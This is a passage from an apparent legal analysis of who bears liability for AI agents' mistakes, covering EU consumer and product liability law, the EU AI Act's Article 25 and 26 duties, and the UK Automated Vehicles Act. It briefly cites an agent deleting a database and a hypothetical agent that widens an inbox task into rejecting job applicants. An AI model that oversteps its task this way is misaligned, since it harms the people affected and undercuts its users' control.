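SpaceXSI has a reasonable reply, because a court must consider the whole contract and the company accepts responsibility in its European terms for losses caused by its own breach. The attribution clause might then cover only other losses, which would be much fairer. But an ordinary consumer would struggle to work this out, and suppliers must write their terms in plain language. If the meaning is doubtful, the reading more favourable to the consumer applies.

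Suppliers also take a risk when they write a clause too broadly. The Court of Justice held in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) that national courts may not replace an unfair term with a milder version. If a court finds the attribution clause unfair, SpaceXSI cannot rely on any part of it, although the consumer must still prove that SpaceXSI broke the contract and caused the loss.

The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 also weakens "as is" disclaimers. A supplier must provide a digital service of the quality consumers can reasonably expect, unless it specifically tells the consumer which feature falls short and gets their separate, express agreement. A general disclaimer meets neither condition. National law governs compensation, but the directive lets the consumer demand a repair, a price reduction or, for serious faults, an end to the contract.

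Potentially unfair clauses evidently remain on the internet despite legal protection. Pandit and colleagues consider the terms they studied potentially unfair, and they cite earlier work by Marco Loos and Joasia Luzak, who concluded that many terms of Google, Facebook and Twitter were unlikely to pass the 1993 test.

### German rules on standard terms between businesses

The 1993 directive protects only consumers, but German law gives companies similar protection. Under section 307 of the German Civil Code, a standard term is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party contrary to good faith, even when both parties are businesses. Courts are especially suspicious of terms that undermine the purpose of the contract.

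A supplier therefore cannot use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence or for breaching its "cardinal duties", the ones that make the contract worth having. If it breaches such a duty through ordinary negligence, it may limit its liability, but not below the foreseeable loss typical of that kind of contract.

This could change the result for the small company that lost its customer records. Keeping the records intact is arguably a cardinal duty of an agent that manages them, and the €120 cap is far below the typical cost of losing them, so a German court would probably strike out the cap without substituting a higher one. Once the company proved a breach, the supplier would have to show that it was not at fault. The company could recover up to €50,000, though the court might reduce the award substantially if the company had kept no backup. In *Mortenson*, by contrast, Washington's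 Supreme Court limited a business's recovery to the price of its software.

A supplier can avoid these rules by negotiating the clause with a real willingness to change it. It may also choose another country's law for a cross-border contract, and a small firm that clicks "accept" usually accepts that choice too. Consumers are better protected, because a supplier that targets their country generally cannot use a foreign law to take away their mandatory rights. Large German companies have long complained that the rules are too strict for deals between equals, which is a fair criticism when both sides have lawyers but a weak one when a customer buys a €20 subscription.

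### Industry's objections to the directive

German business groups objected most strongly to the rules on evidence. DIHK, the umbrella body for the country's chambers of commerce, argued in its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) that compulsory disclosure contradicts basic principles of German civil procedure. It warned that companies would need elaborate documentation to defend themselves against fishing expeditions, in which a claimant demands files in the hope of finding something useful.

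The BDI, Germany's main industry federation, argues in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister des Bundestages, 2026) that the reform shifts a balanced system against manufacturers and invites abusive lawsuits. It also criticises the end of liability limits. Germany's old law capped a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from the same defect at €85 million. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the German states, also drew attention to the costs for manufacturers, particularly component makers.

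The directive addresses several of these objections. A claimant must show that the claim is plausible before a court can order disclosure, and the court may order only what is necessary and proportionate. Courts must also be able to protect trade secrets, for instance by closing part of a hearing. According to the recitals, the presumptions do not reverse the burden of proof.

These safeguards address the complaint about fishing expeditions fairly well, but not the one about cost. A company has to keep good records to rebut a presumption, and that costs money even if nobody sues. But with AI agents, the same records would also help suppliers find faults and users understand what went wrong. The supplier can also produce them far more cheaply than a customer can reconstruct events from outside.

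Small developers have a more sympathetic complaint. Januschewsky, who builds apps with Claude Code and was about to start testing one with outside users, thinks the new liability matters more to small software businesses than the EU AI Act. A developer like this counts as the manufacturer of code that an agent wrote, and Anthropic's terms may leave them unable to recover the cost of the agent's mistakes. The directive lets small companies that make software components agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that it will not seek reimbursement from them, but this does not help developers who sell an app directly to the public.

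### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Germany, a large member state, has passed its law in time. Nicolas reports that the Bundestag adopted the law in October, that it applies from 9 December, and that it is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989.

On 25 November, the French government presented a new bill adapting national law to various EU rules, according to Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*. Parliament had still not adopted the previous bill of this kind, actuEL DJ reported in *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*. Any reform that depends on either bill will probably miss the deadline. Smaller countries are also late. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

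Delays matter because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. If a country has no new law in force, a family there can't sue the supplier under the directive. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the family may be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring fault-based claims over harm caused by AI. It would have covered cases that product liability does not. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. Businesses could also have used these rules, for any loss that national law compensates.

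The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and formally withdrew it on 6 October, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. The Commission's official reason was that it foresaw no agreement among the EU's lawmakers. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

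The proposal could have made the supplier's carelessness easier to prove in countries whose law allows the small company to claim for its €50,000 loss. It would not have made suppliers strictly liable for that loss, and it would have left contracts largely unchanged. Without the proposal, the company must depend on its contract and on national rules, which vary by member state.

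## The EU AI Act's duties for deployers

The withdrawn directive would have helped people claim compensation after an accident. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly tries to prevent accidents by requiring companies that build and use risky AI systems to take precautions. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and its duties differ from the deployer's. Several of the deployer's duties depend on how much control it has, whereas Anthropic's and SpaceXSI's attribution clauses apply regardless of control. But a small firm that uses an agent for a purpose its supplier forbids can take on a provider's duties with very little of the control a provider has.

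### Which agents count as high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

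The same agent can therefore be high-risk in one office and not in another. Sorting job applications and judging whether a person should get a loan are on the list. Writing code and paying invoices are not, so the duties would not have covered PocketOS's coding agent or the workshop's misdirected $4,800 payment. The duties also don't cover people who use an agent for personal, non-professional purposes, because the Act does not count them as deployers.

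The Act has no special rules for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the general rules for AI systems and models cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises suppliers to ask "what will deployers use our agent for" and which uses are reasonably foreseeable, rather than whether their technology is high-risk.

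Providers and deployers of agents outside the high-risk category have much lighter duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, and must mark artificial content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and take steps to help their staff understand AI. These duties do not include giving users a log, a stop button or a way to undo a mistake.

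Annex III has an exception for systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, such as renaming job application files. An agent that ranks the applicants does not qualify, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. A company also can't avoid the high-risk category by having a manager make the final choice. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's view is that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not affect its classification.

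### The postponed timetable

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with all the changes marked.

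One official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows a published standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Systems that reach the market before the new dates stay outside the duties until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a supplier sells the first copy of a recruitment agent in March 2027, a firm that starts using the same agent in 2029 may still have no duties under the high-risk rules. But few agents go two years without a major change. If a new model counts as a significant change in design, the supplier could immediately trigger its customers' duties by installing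 one. The Commission has planned guidelines on the closely related question of what counts as a "substantial modification", according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### What Article 26 requires of a deployer

Suppose the furniture workshop is in the EU, wants to hire two joiners and receives 200 applications. It buys an AI agent that the supplier sells for recruitment, and the supplier accepts the role of provider. Once the rules apply, Article 26 sets out the workshop's duties.

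The workshop must use the agent according to the provider's instructions. It must also assign oversight of the agent to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. A trainee who isn't allowed to overrule the agent's ranking would not qualify. Article 26 thus pairs responsibility with authority, as the US aviation rule on pilots does. The workshop is otherwise free to organise its own staff.

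The workshop must then monitor the agent. If it has reason to think the agent may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. For example, if the workshop notices that the agent never shortlists anyone over 50, it cannot keep using it just because the software works as sold. After a serious incident, the workshop must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

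The workshop must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. A rejected applicant may be able to ask the workshop, not the provider, to explain the agent's role in the decision and the main reasons for it. The workshop will need the provider's help to answer well.

Two of the duties expressly depend on control. The workshop must make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data". It is therefore responsible for the documents it chooses to upload, but not for information the agent fetches from a database that the provider selected.

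The workshop must also keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. The provider has a matching duty for logs under its own control. This division is sensible, since each company keeps the records it has. But neither duty covers a third company, such as the maker of a connected tool, which leaves a gap if that company holds the useful log.

The duty to suspend use fits this pattern too, although the Act does not mention control there. A customer with no stop button can still decide not to restart the agent. A deployer can reasonably meet all of these duties, provided the provider has done its part.

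### What the provider has to supply

Articles 13 and 14 set out much of what the provider must do. Article 13 requires the provider to supply clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The table lists these and related duties alongside the five operational controls.

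| Control | What the provider must supply | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | A stated purpose, known risks and measures for human oversight | Stay within the instructions |
| See | Automatic logs, and information needed to interpret results and notice anomalies | Monitor the system and keep the logs it controls |
| Stop | A "stop" button or similar way to halt the system safely | Suspend use when the system may present a risk |
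| Undo | A way to disregard, override or reverse an output | No specific duty |
| Configure or keep stable | Information on planned changes and maintenance, and a new assessment after a substantial modification | Follow the instructions |

This is far more than SpaceXSI and Anthropic promise in their consumer contracts. The row on undoing actions is still the weakest. The workshop's manager can reverse the output by moving a rejected applicant back onto the shortlist, but this is too late if the agent has already sent the rejection and the applicant has taken another job.

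Article 14 also requires providers to design the system so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine. Anthropic's experiment with permission requests suggests that awareness alone won't make human checks reliable.

The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, but it may also identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The workshop has to follow the provider's instructions, so if it is instructed to compare every ranking with the original application, it breaks the law by skipping the comparison. A provider could be tempted to write long instructions instead of building better controls. The Act limits this by keeping the provider responsible for a design that people can oversee effectively. Regulators will have to decide when a provider's instructions leave too much to the deployer.

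### A general-purpose agent and 200 job applications

Suppose the workshop uses the general-purpose agent it already pays €20 a month for, instead of buying a recruitment agent. The supplier's terms forbid all high-risk uses, but the office manager has never read them. The manager uploads the 200 applications, asks the agent to choose the best ten, and lets it email rejections to the other 190.

Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer becomes the provider if it changes an AI system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) concludes that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would likely count as such a change. The workshop would then have the provider's duties under Article 16 as well as its duties as a deployer.

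A court would probably prefer Schnurr's reading, because otherwise no one would be the provider of a high-risk system, and the applicants would lose the Act's main protections as soon as an employer ignored the terms. A lawyer for the workshop could still argue that typing a request doesn't change a product's purpose. The Act defines "intended purpose" by what the original provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside that purpose. On this argument, the workshop misused the agent without changing its purpose.

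Under Article 25(2), the original provider must normally cooperate closely with the new provider and give it the necessary information and technical access. The Omnibus specified that this includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also made failure to cooperate punishable by a fine.

But the paragraph does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The workshop's supplier specified this in its terms, so it does not owe the workshop documents, a list of failure modes or access. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the amended Article 25(2) only partially deals with the need for companies in the chain to coordinate.

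The exception's wording is ambiguous. Article 25(2) also releases the original provider from its role as provider of the changed system, so saying that the whole paragraph "shall not apply" could cancel that release too. But the rest of the sentence mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents, so the release was probably meant to survive. The workshop would then bear the provider's duties alone.

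### Which duties the workshop could meet

A workshop with no access to the model could handle some of a provider's duties but not others:

| Provider's duty | What the workshop could do | What it could not do without the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | List the ways its own hiring could go wrong and test for them | Repair a fault in the model |
| Check the data used to develop the system | Choose suitable test applications | Examine or correct the training data |
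| Write technical documentation | Describe how it uses the agent, on a simplified form for small firms | Describe how the model was designed and trained |
| Record events automatically | Save what it can see | Add logs the product does not produce |
| Provide for human oversight | Require a manager to approve every rejection | Add a stop button |
| Ensure accuracy and security | Measure errors on old applications | Keep accuracy steady after an update, or protect the model from tampering |
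| Run a quality system | Do most of it, partly in a simplified form | Control changes to the product |
| Assess the system, declare that it complies and register it | Complete the forms | Support the declaration with evidence |
| Monitor and correct the system after release | Report incidents and stop using the agent | Correct the model |

Schnurr's paper examines six of the areas in which a provider may need information from its suppliers: risk management, data governance, accuracy and security, record-keeping, monitoring after release and incident reporting. A large employer with its own engineers would have the same problem, but could test the agent more thoroughly and might be able to negotiate better terms.

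The workshop can learn a good deal about bias by testing the agent from outside. It could take 100 old applications, change only the first name from a man's to a woman's, and compare the agent's decisions. It should also run the unchanged applications twice, because the agent may answer the same question differently each time. If three decisions change between identical runs but 15 change with the name, the workshop has good reason to suspect bias. But it cannot retrain the model, and its results may not apply once the supplier installs a new one.

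Missing records are another problem. The original supplier is not the provider of a high-risk system, so the Act does not require it to keep logs for six months. If it deletes its records after 30 days, as SpaceXSI normally does for business customers, and an applicant complains after three months, the workshop may have only the emails it sent and the list of names it received.

For Annex III systems used in recruitment, the provider assesses the system itself, without an outside inspector. This is cheaper, but the workshop would have to declare that the agent meets requirements it has no way to check. In practice, Article 25(1)(c) therefore bans this use for a firm like the workshop.

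### When the supplier's exclusion fails

A supplier's terms may not settle whether its system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take into account everything the supplier publishes about the product. If its examples or marketing promote a use that its terms forbid, the terms alone do not keep the system out of the high-risk category. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the supplier's materials.

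If the supplier's website shows the agent ranking job applicants, then on the Commission's reading the agent was high-risk from the start. The supplier is its provider, Article 25(1)(c) does not apply, and the workshop is an ordinary deployer. The workshop's legal position may therefore depend on an advertisement that the office manager never saw. The supplier can delete that page, so a copy of it could be the most useful evidence the workshop has.

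The Commission also treats high-risk uses as part of an agent's intended purpose if the supplier presents the agent as useful for almost any task and does not consistently exclude those uses. The supplier is then probably a provider itself. Suppliers of general-purpose agents therefore have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses everywhere, and those that do owe customers like the workshop no help.

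The improved duty to cooperate therefore has little effect on general-purpose agents, but it would matter more for a narrower product. Suppose a company sells an agent for summarising customers' emails and never mentions recruitment or other high-risk uses. If the workshop uses it to rank applicants, the workshop may become the provider, but the company would have to help because it has not excluded high-risk uses.

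The draft seems to let a supplier exclude a use by stating the exclusion clearly in every document, without building anything to prevent that use. An agent can usually tell when it is reading a job application, so the supplier could make it refuse to rank applicants, or at least display a warning first. The draft seems to require neither, even if the agent then ranks the 200 applicants.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission promised the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on when a deployer becomes a provider. Those matter more for the workshop, because the current draft only lists the circumstances in which this can happen.

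### The case for the rule

There is a good argument for treating the workshop this way. A user with no control over the model still decides what to use it for, and the workshop chose a use its supplier had forbidden. The supplier charged €20 a month on the understanding that nobody would use the product for hiring decisions. If it had to prepare documentation for every sensitive use a customer might think of, it would need to charge everyone more or stop selling in Europe.

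The workshop could also do without the agent at little cost. If the office manager spends three minutes on each of the 200 applications, reading them takes ten hours, which costs about €250 at €25 an hour. Or the workshop could choose a product made for recruitment, whose provider would have to supply proper instructions and controls. Without Article 25(1)(c), employers could avoid the Act by buying general-purpose agents, and providers that had paid to comply would lose customers to those that hadn't.

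The rule deters only people who know about it, and a small firm is unlikely to read the Commission's draft guidelines, which run to more than 450 numbered paragraphs. The firm might reasonably assume that a popular office tool is suitable for an ordinary office task. The supplier could have the agent warn the office manager when someone uploads job applications, at very little cost per customer. That makes the supplier a strong candidate for the least-cost avoider, at least until the agent gives a clear warning, after which the workshop is mostly at fault.

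Recruitment products will also be harder to compare than the argument assumes, at least for now. Providers do not have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027, so a firm trying to choose a product responsibly today may find it hard to tell which ones will comply.

Unlike older software, an agent can start a high-risk use that nobody chose. If the office manager asks it only to "clear the inbox", it might find the 200 applications and start rejecting people. It seems wrong to say that the workshop changed the product's purpose when the agent decided what the task included, though a supplier could reply that the workshop gave the agent access to the inbox and should have told it what to leave alone. The Commission's forthcoming guidelines on Article 25 would be a good place to address this.

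### Written agreements with other suppliers

The provider of a recruitment agent usually depends on other companies for the model, the framework and the tools. Article 25(4) requires it to make a written agreement with each of them, specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to the supplies that these agreements cover and made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

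This gives the provider some bargaining power that it would lack as an ordinary customer. If the model supplier normally changes its models without notice, for example, the recruitment company can point out that it has to keep its system's accuracy steady, and ask for warning and time to test a new version. The Act doesn't specify how much help is enough. The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, may recommend voluntary standard contract terms.

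Article 25(4) does not apply to those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence. For example, a company that builds on LangChain's published framework generally cannot demand a written agreement. The exemption is reasonable because volunteers could not negotiate with everyone who downloads their code.

General-purpose AI models are excluded from this exemption, even when their developers publish them for free. The exclusion makes sense because a programmer can read a framework's code to find out what it does, but can learn very little about what a model does from the billions of numbers that make it up. Still, a developer that gives its model away may never learn that someone has built a recruitment agent on it, so it is hard to see how the two would sign an agreement.

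Schnurr raises a similar problem with search engines and other websites that an agent may choose while working. These services are often free but rarely released under an open-source licence, so the exemption probably doesn't cover them. The company behind the website may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Longer supply chains make this worse, because the company that sells an agent may lack full information about another company's model inside it.

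Schnurr also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if they find the duty to share information too uncertain or too heavy. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project or gave it input, and some of them have an interest in light duties. The warning is still plausible, because Article 25(2) already lets suppliers avoid the duty to cooperate by excluding high-risk uses.

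A court would probably not let the workshop use Article 25(4) to get the help that Article 25(2) denies it, because that would make the exception in Article 25(2) almost pointless. Read alone, Article 25(4) would seem to require a written agreement, since the supplier provides an AI system that the workshop uses for a high-risk purpose and the article has no exception for forbidden uses. In any case, the supplier could close the workshop's account for breaking the terms.

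### Fines and compensation

A company that breaks its duties as a provider or deployer of a high-risk system can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is whichever is lower. If the workshop has a turnover of €2 million, the most it could pay for such a breach is

min(€15 million, 0.03 × €2 million) = €60,000

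A supplier with a turnover of €20 billion that unlawfully refused to cooperate could face a fine of up to €600 million. When setting a fine, authorities have to consider the circumstances, including the interests of small firms. An authority could take into account that the office manager didn't know about the rule and stopped as soon as they learned of it.

The workshop and its supplier may answer to different authorities. If one company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office generally supervises that company, while a national authority supervises the workshop. The AI Office can order the supplier to keep documents, give access to its system and explain how it works. The AI Office could use this power to find out what went wrong, but the workshop cannot use it to get the documents. If the national authority suspects that the supplier broke the Act, it can ask the AI Office to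 investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

None of the money from a fine goes to the rejected applicants. Fines that the AI Office collects go into the EU's budget. An applicant can complain to an authority, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. To get it, they would have to sue under another law, most likely national discrimination law, and the employer is the obvious defendant. The Product Liability Directive won't help, because it doesn't cover discrimination.

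The workshop would also struggle to recover its losses from the supplier, whose terms it broke. Under an indemnity like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms, it might even have to reimburse the supplier if an applicant sued them both.

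## The UK Automated Vehicles Act and proposals to tie liability to control

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who lets an approved car drive itself generally commits no offence if it drives badly, and a company has to answer for the driving instead. This is roughly the reverse of the EU AI Act, which can give a small workshop a provider's duties but almost none of a provider's power over the model.

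### Who answers for the driving

The transport secretary must first authorise the vehicle. To pass the "self-driving test", it must have a feature that can drive it safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The government must set the safety standard with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorisation covers particular features in particular places and conditions, so a car might be authorised to drive itself on dry motorways but not in snowy villages. A system that needs the driver's constant attention, like Tesla's Autopilot in the *Benavides* crash, cannot pass.

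Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps passing the test. The entity must be competent, reputable and financially sound. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, the entity needs enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and pay any penalties, though insurance might count towards this. If a car breaks traffic law, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. A ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), also lists fines and orders to provide redress.

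While the feature is on, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, they are not guilty of offences arising from how the car drives, such as running a red light. For other purposes they still count as the driver. They must hold a licence, stay awake and sober, and remain able to take over. They are also liable for unpaid tolls and for where they leave the car parked. Part 2 also provides that the user is not treated as causing the car's behaviour when they did not in fact cause it, which is nearly the opposite of an attribution clause.

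The immunity covers only offences and penalty charges. Compensation mostly falls under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay when a self-driving car causes an accident. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Mark Harper, then transport secretary, told MPs that the insurer would pay a claimant whether the car or the person had been driving, according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] Debate*. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to find out who was in control.

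### The request to take over

Some cars will need a person to drive part of the journey. These cars issue a "transition demand", a request to take over within a set time. The government must make rules so that, as far as reasonably practicable, the user can notice the demand and has long enough to respond. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, and if the user never responds, it must handle that safely too, for instance by stopping.

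| Situation | Does the user answer for the driving? |
|---|---|
| The feature is on | No |
| The car has issued a demand and the time has not run out | No |
| The user takes over but cannot avoid an offence that the car's driving caused | No, if they drive as a careful and competent driver would |
| The time has run out and the user has not responded | Yes, unless the car fails to deal with this safely |
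| The user has tampered with the car so that the feature works where it has no authorisation | Yes |

A user who relies on the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, usually, that the time had not run out. The best evidence will probably be the car's records. The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share information, and according to the ministerial statement, insurers will need time-stamped data showing whether the system was on. A user accused of an offence needs the same data, so the sharing rules should cover users as well as insurers.

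### Doubts about the handover

Even a user with perfect records may not be able to take over safely in the time allowed. Parliament's 2023 debate on the bill covered how long a person who feels like a passenger needs to start paying attention again (Johnson, 2023, *The road to automated vehicles*). One suggestion was a levy or compensation scheme for the transition.

The Act does not set the length of the transition period. A United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds, while a draft UN regulation on automated driving leaves the manufacturer to justify its own figure. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* describes an older simulator study in which 26 people travelling at 70 miles per hour took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when there was no emergency. A car at that speed covers about 800 metres in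 25.7 seconds.

The government commissioned a larger study, the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025). Researchers put 97 people in driving simulators at two universities for eight trials each. While the car drove itself, participants did tasks such as watching a film on a phone, reading a magazine or solving a puzzle. After two to four minutes, a beep and a visual alert signalled them to take over.

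Some participants took longer than ten seconds to take over driving, and even putting the lid back on a pen could slow them down. Those using phones often took over quickly but kept using their phones while they drove. Participants rarely checked their mirrors. The researchers concluded that the variation raised concerns about whether ten seconds is enough.

The slow responses are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody told the participants about the ten-second limit. They had 30 seconds to take over and were told to do so as soon as they felt ready and safe. The quick but distracted responses are more worrying. The car has to cope safely if a user ignores the demand, but if the user grabs the wheel after three seconds without looking around, the car stops driving and the user becomes responsible for their own mistakes. A court would judge them by what a careful driver would do "in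 the circumstances", which may help. But the Act gives the most protection to people who wait until they are ready, and many users will instinctively grab the wheel instead.

The government has partly addressed the risk that users will be distracted when they need to take over. They may watch the car's built-in screen, which will switch off automatically when the car demands that they take control, but they may not use a handheld phone.

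### Advertising and progress so far

A driver who wrongly believes that a car can drive itself may stop watching the road. From 7 January 2027, businesses may use eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous", in consumer marketing only for vehicles that the government has approved as self-driving. According to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), the restriction is meant to stop drivers from misunderstanding or over-relying on automated features. Descriptions of specific features, such as "autonomous emergency braking", remain lawful.

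"Autopilot" is not on the list, but the Act also creates a broader offence of marketing an unapproved vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Either offence carries up to two years in prison, and directors can be personally guilty. A similar rule for AI agents would make it hard to advertise an agent as working unsupervised while the terms make the user responsible for monitoring it.

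Most of the Act is not yet in operation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles, and its consultation on a draft ran until 9 September 2026. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). So no driver has yet had the immunity, and nobody knows how courts will treat a bad handover.

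Passenger services are further ahead. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a permit scheme for taxi- and bus-like services took effect on 15 May, and applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later. These services may have no driver. Under the full regime, a licensed operator would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a driverless journey, and passengers would not have to take over the driving.

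### Three legal techniques

The Act matches responsibility to control in three ways, each of which also appears in a proposal or law more closely related to AI agents.

One technique is to **require the control**. Under British law, a car that needs to hand driving back to its user can be authorised only if it can warn the user and cope if they do not respond. The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model laws, took a similar approach in its 2025 model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Broadly, the consumer is responsible for the contracts, and the supplier must design the assistant so that the consumer stays in control, for example by letting them block a purchase in advance or switch the assistant off. The rules have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them.

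Another approach is to **make the user's liability conditional** on having had control. A British user-in-charge is not responsible for failing to take over unless the car issued a proper demand and gave them time. Section 10 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, has applied the same idea to online mistakes for decades. Suppose someone wants one chair, types "11", and a shop's automated system accepts the order without giving them a chance to check it. The buyer can cancel if they promptly tell the shop, follow reasonable instructions for returning the chairs, and have not benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms. Section 10 does not protect a buyer who was shown the order and confirmed it.

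Section 10 would rarely help the user of an AI agent directly. It protects individuals who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's automated system, whereas an AI agent's user needs protection from mistakes made by their own agent. It also works by cancelling a transaction, which is little use when an agent has deleted a database. But its principle could apply more widely: a company cannot hold customers to an error it gave them no chance to catch.

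The remaining technique is to put liability on whoever holds the control, as Britain does with the self-driving entity. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation that would have made "operators" of AI systems liable for harm to others. It covered frontend operators, who had some control over a system's risks and benefited from using it, and backend operators, who continuously defined its features and provided data and essential support. Operators of high-risk systems would have been liable even if they had been careful. Operators of other systems could have avoided liability by proving that they were not at fault, for instance because they had chosen, monitored and updated the system properly.

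A victim could have claimed the full amount from any liable operator. The operators would then have divided the cost according to their degrees of control over the risk. If a court gave an agent's supplier 70% of the control and the furniture workshop 30%, and the workshop had paid a victim €50,000, it could recover

0.70 × €50,000 = €35,000

So the proposal would not have excused users, and the workshop would still have paid €15,000. The European Commission never turned the proposal into law, and the Commission's withdrawn AI Liability Directive did not divide losses this way.

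### Applying the techniques to an agent framework

A law on controls could start by requiring any framework that a company sells or hosts to include a spending limit, a list of approved payees, a log the user can keep, a stop button, a delay before permanent deletion and notice of model changes. The EU AI Act already requires some of this for high-risk systems, under Articles 14 and 26. Approving every agent in advance, as Britain will with vehicles, would be too slow for software that changes weekly. A regulator could instead publish a standard, let suppliers test their own products, and investigate complaints. It should judge the test results and not just whether a button exists. For example, it could insert payments to the wrong account and measure how many the product stops.

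Conditional liability would need no regulator. After a loss, a judge would decide whether the user had a fair chance to prevent it, and would enforce the attribution clause only if they did. This would cost the state little, but the users who need the protection would have to sue, and suppliers could not be sure in advance which controls were good enough. A published standard could help with both problems if the law presumed that a product without the listed controls had given the user no fair chance.

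Dividing liability by control would also leave the decision to a court, with more room for compromise. It suits cases like PocketOS, where several companies shared control, but its outcomes are probably the hardest to predict. Two experts could easily disagree about whether Railway's power to delay a deletion amounted to 40% or 60% of the control.

The techniques give similar answers for the workshop's misdirected $4,800:

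| What happened | Attribution clause | Liability tied to control |
|---|---|---|
| The framework had no way to check payees | Workshop pays | Supplier pays most or all |
| The framework could check payees, but the supplier left this off and hid the setting | Workshop pays | Supplier pays most or all |
| The framework clearly warned that the account was new, and the bookkeeper approved the payment | Workshop pays | Workshop pays most or all |
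| The workshop switched the check off after a clear warning | Workshop pays | Workshop pays most or all |

A user who switches off a control should bear only the losses it would have prevented. If the workshop disables payee checks and the agent then deletes the workshop's customer records, the missing check is irrelevant. The British Act is similarly narrow. A user-in-charge loses immunity for tampering only if they deliberately cause the feature to work where it has no authorisation, or know that someone else has done so. The user must also have a real choice, and a supplier offers little choice if the control interrupts people so often that the product is useless with it on.

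### "Delegation rights"

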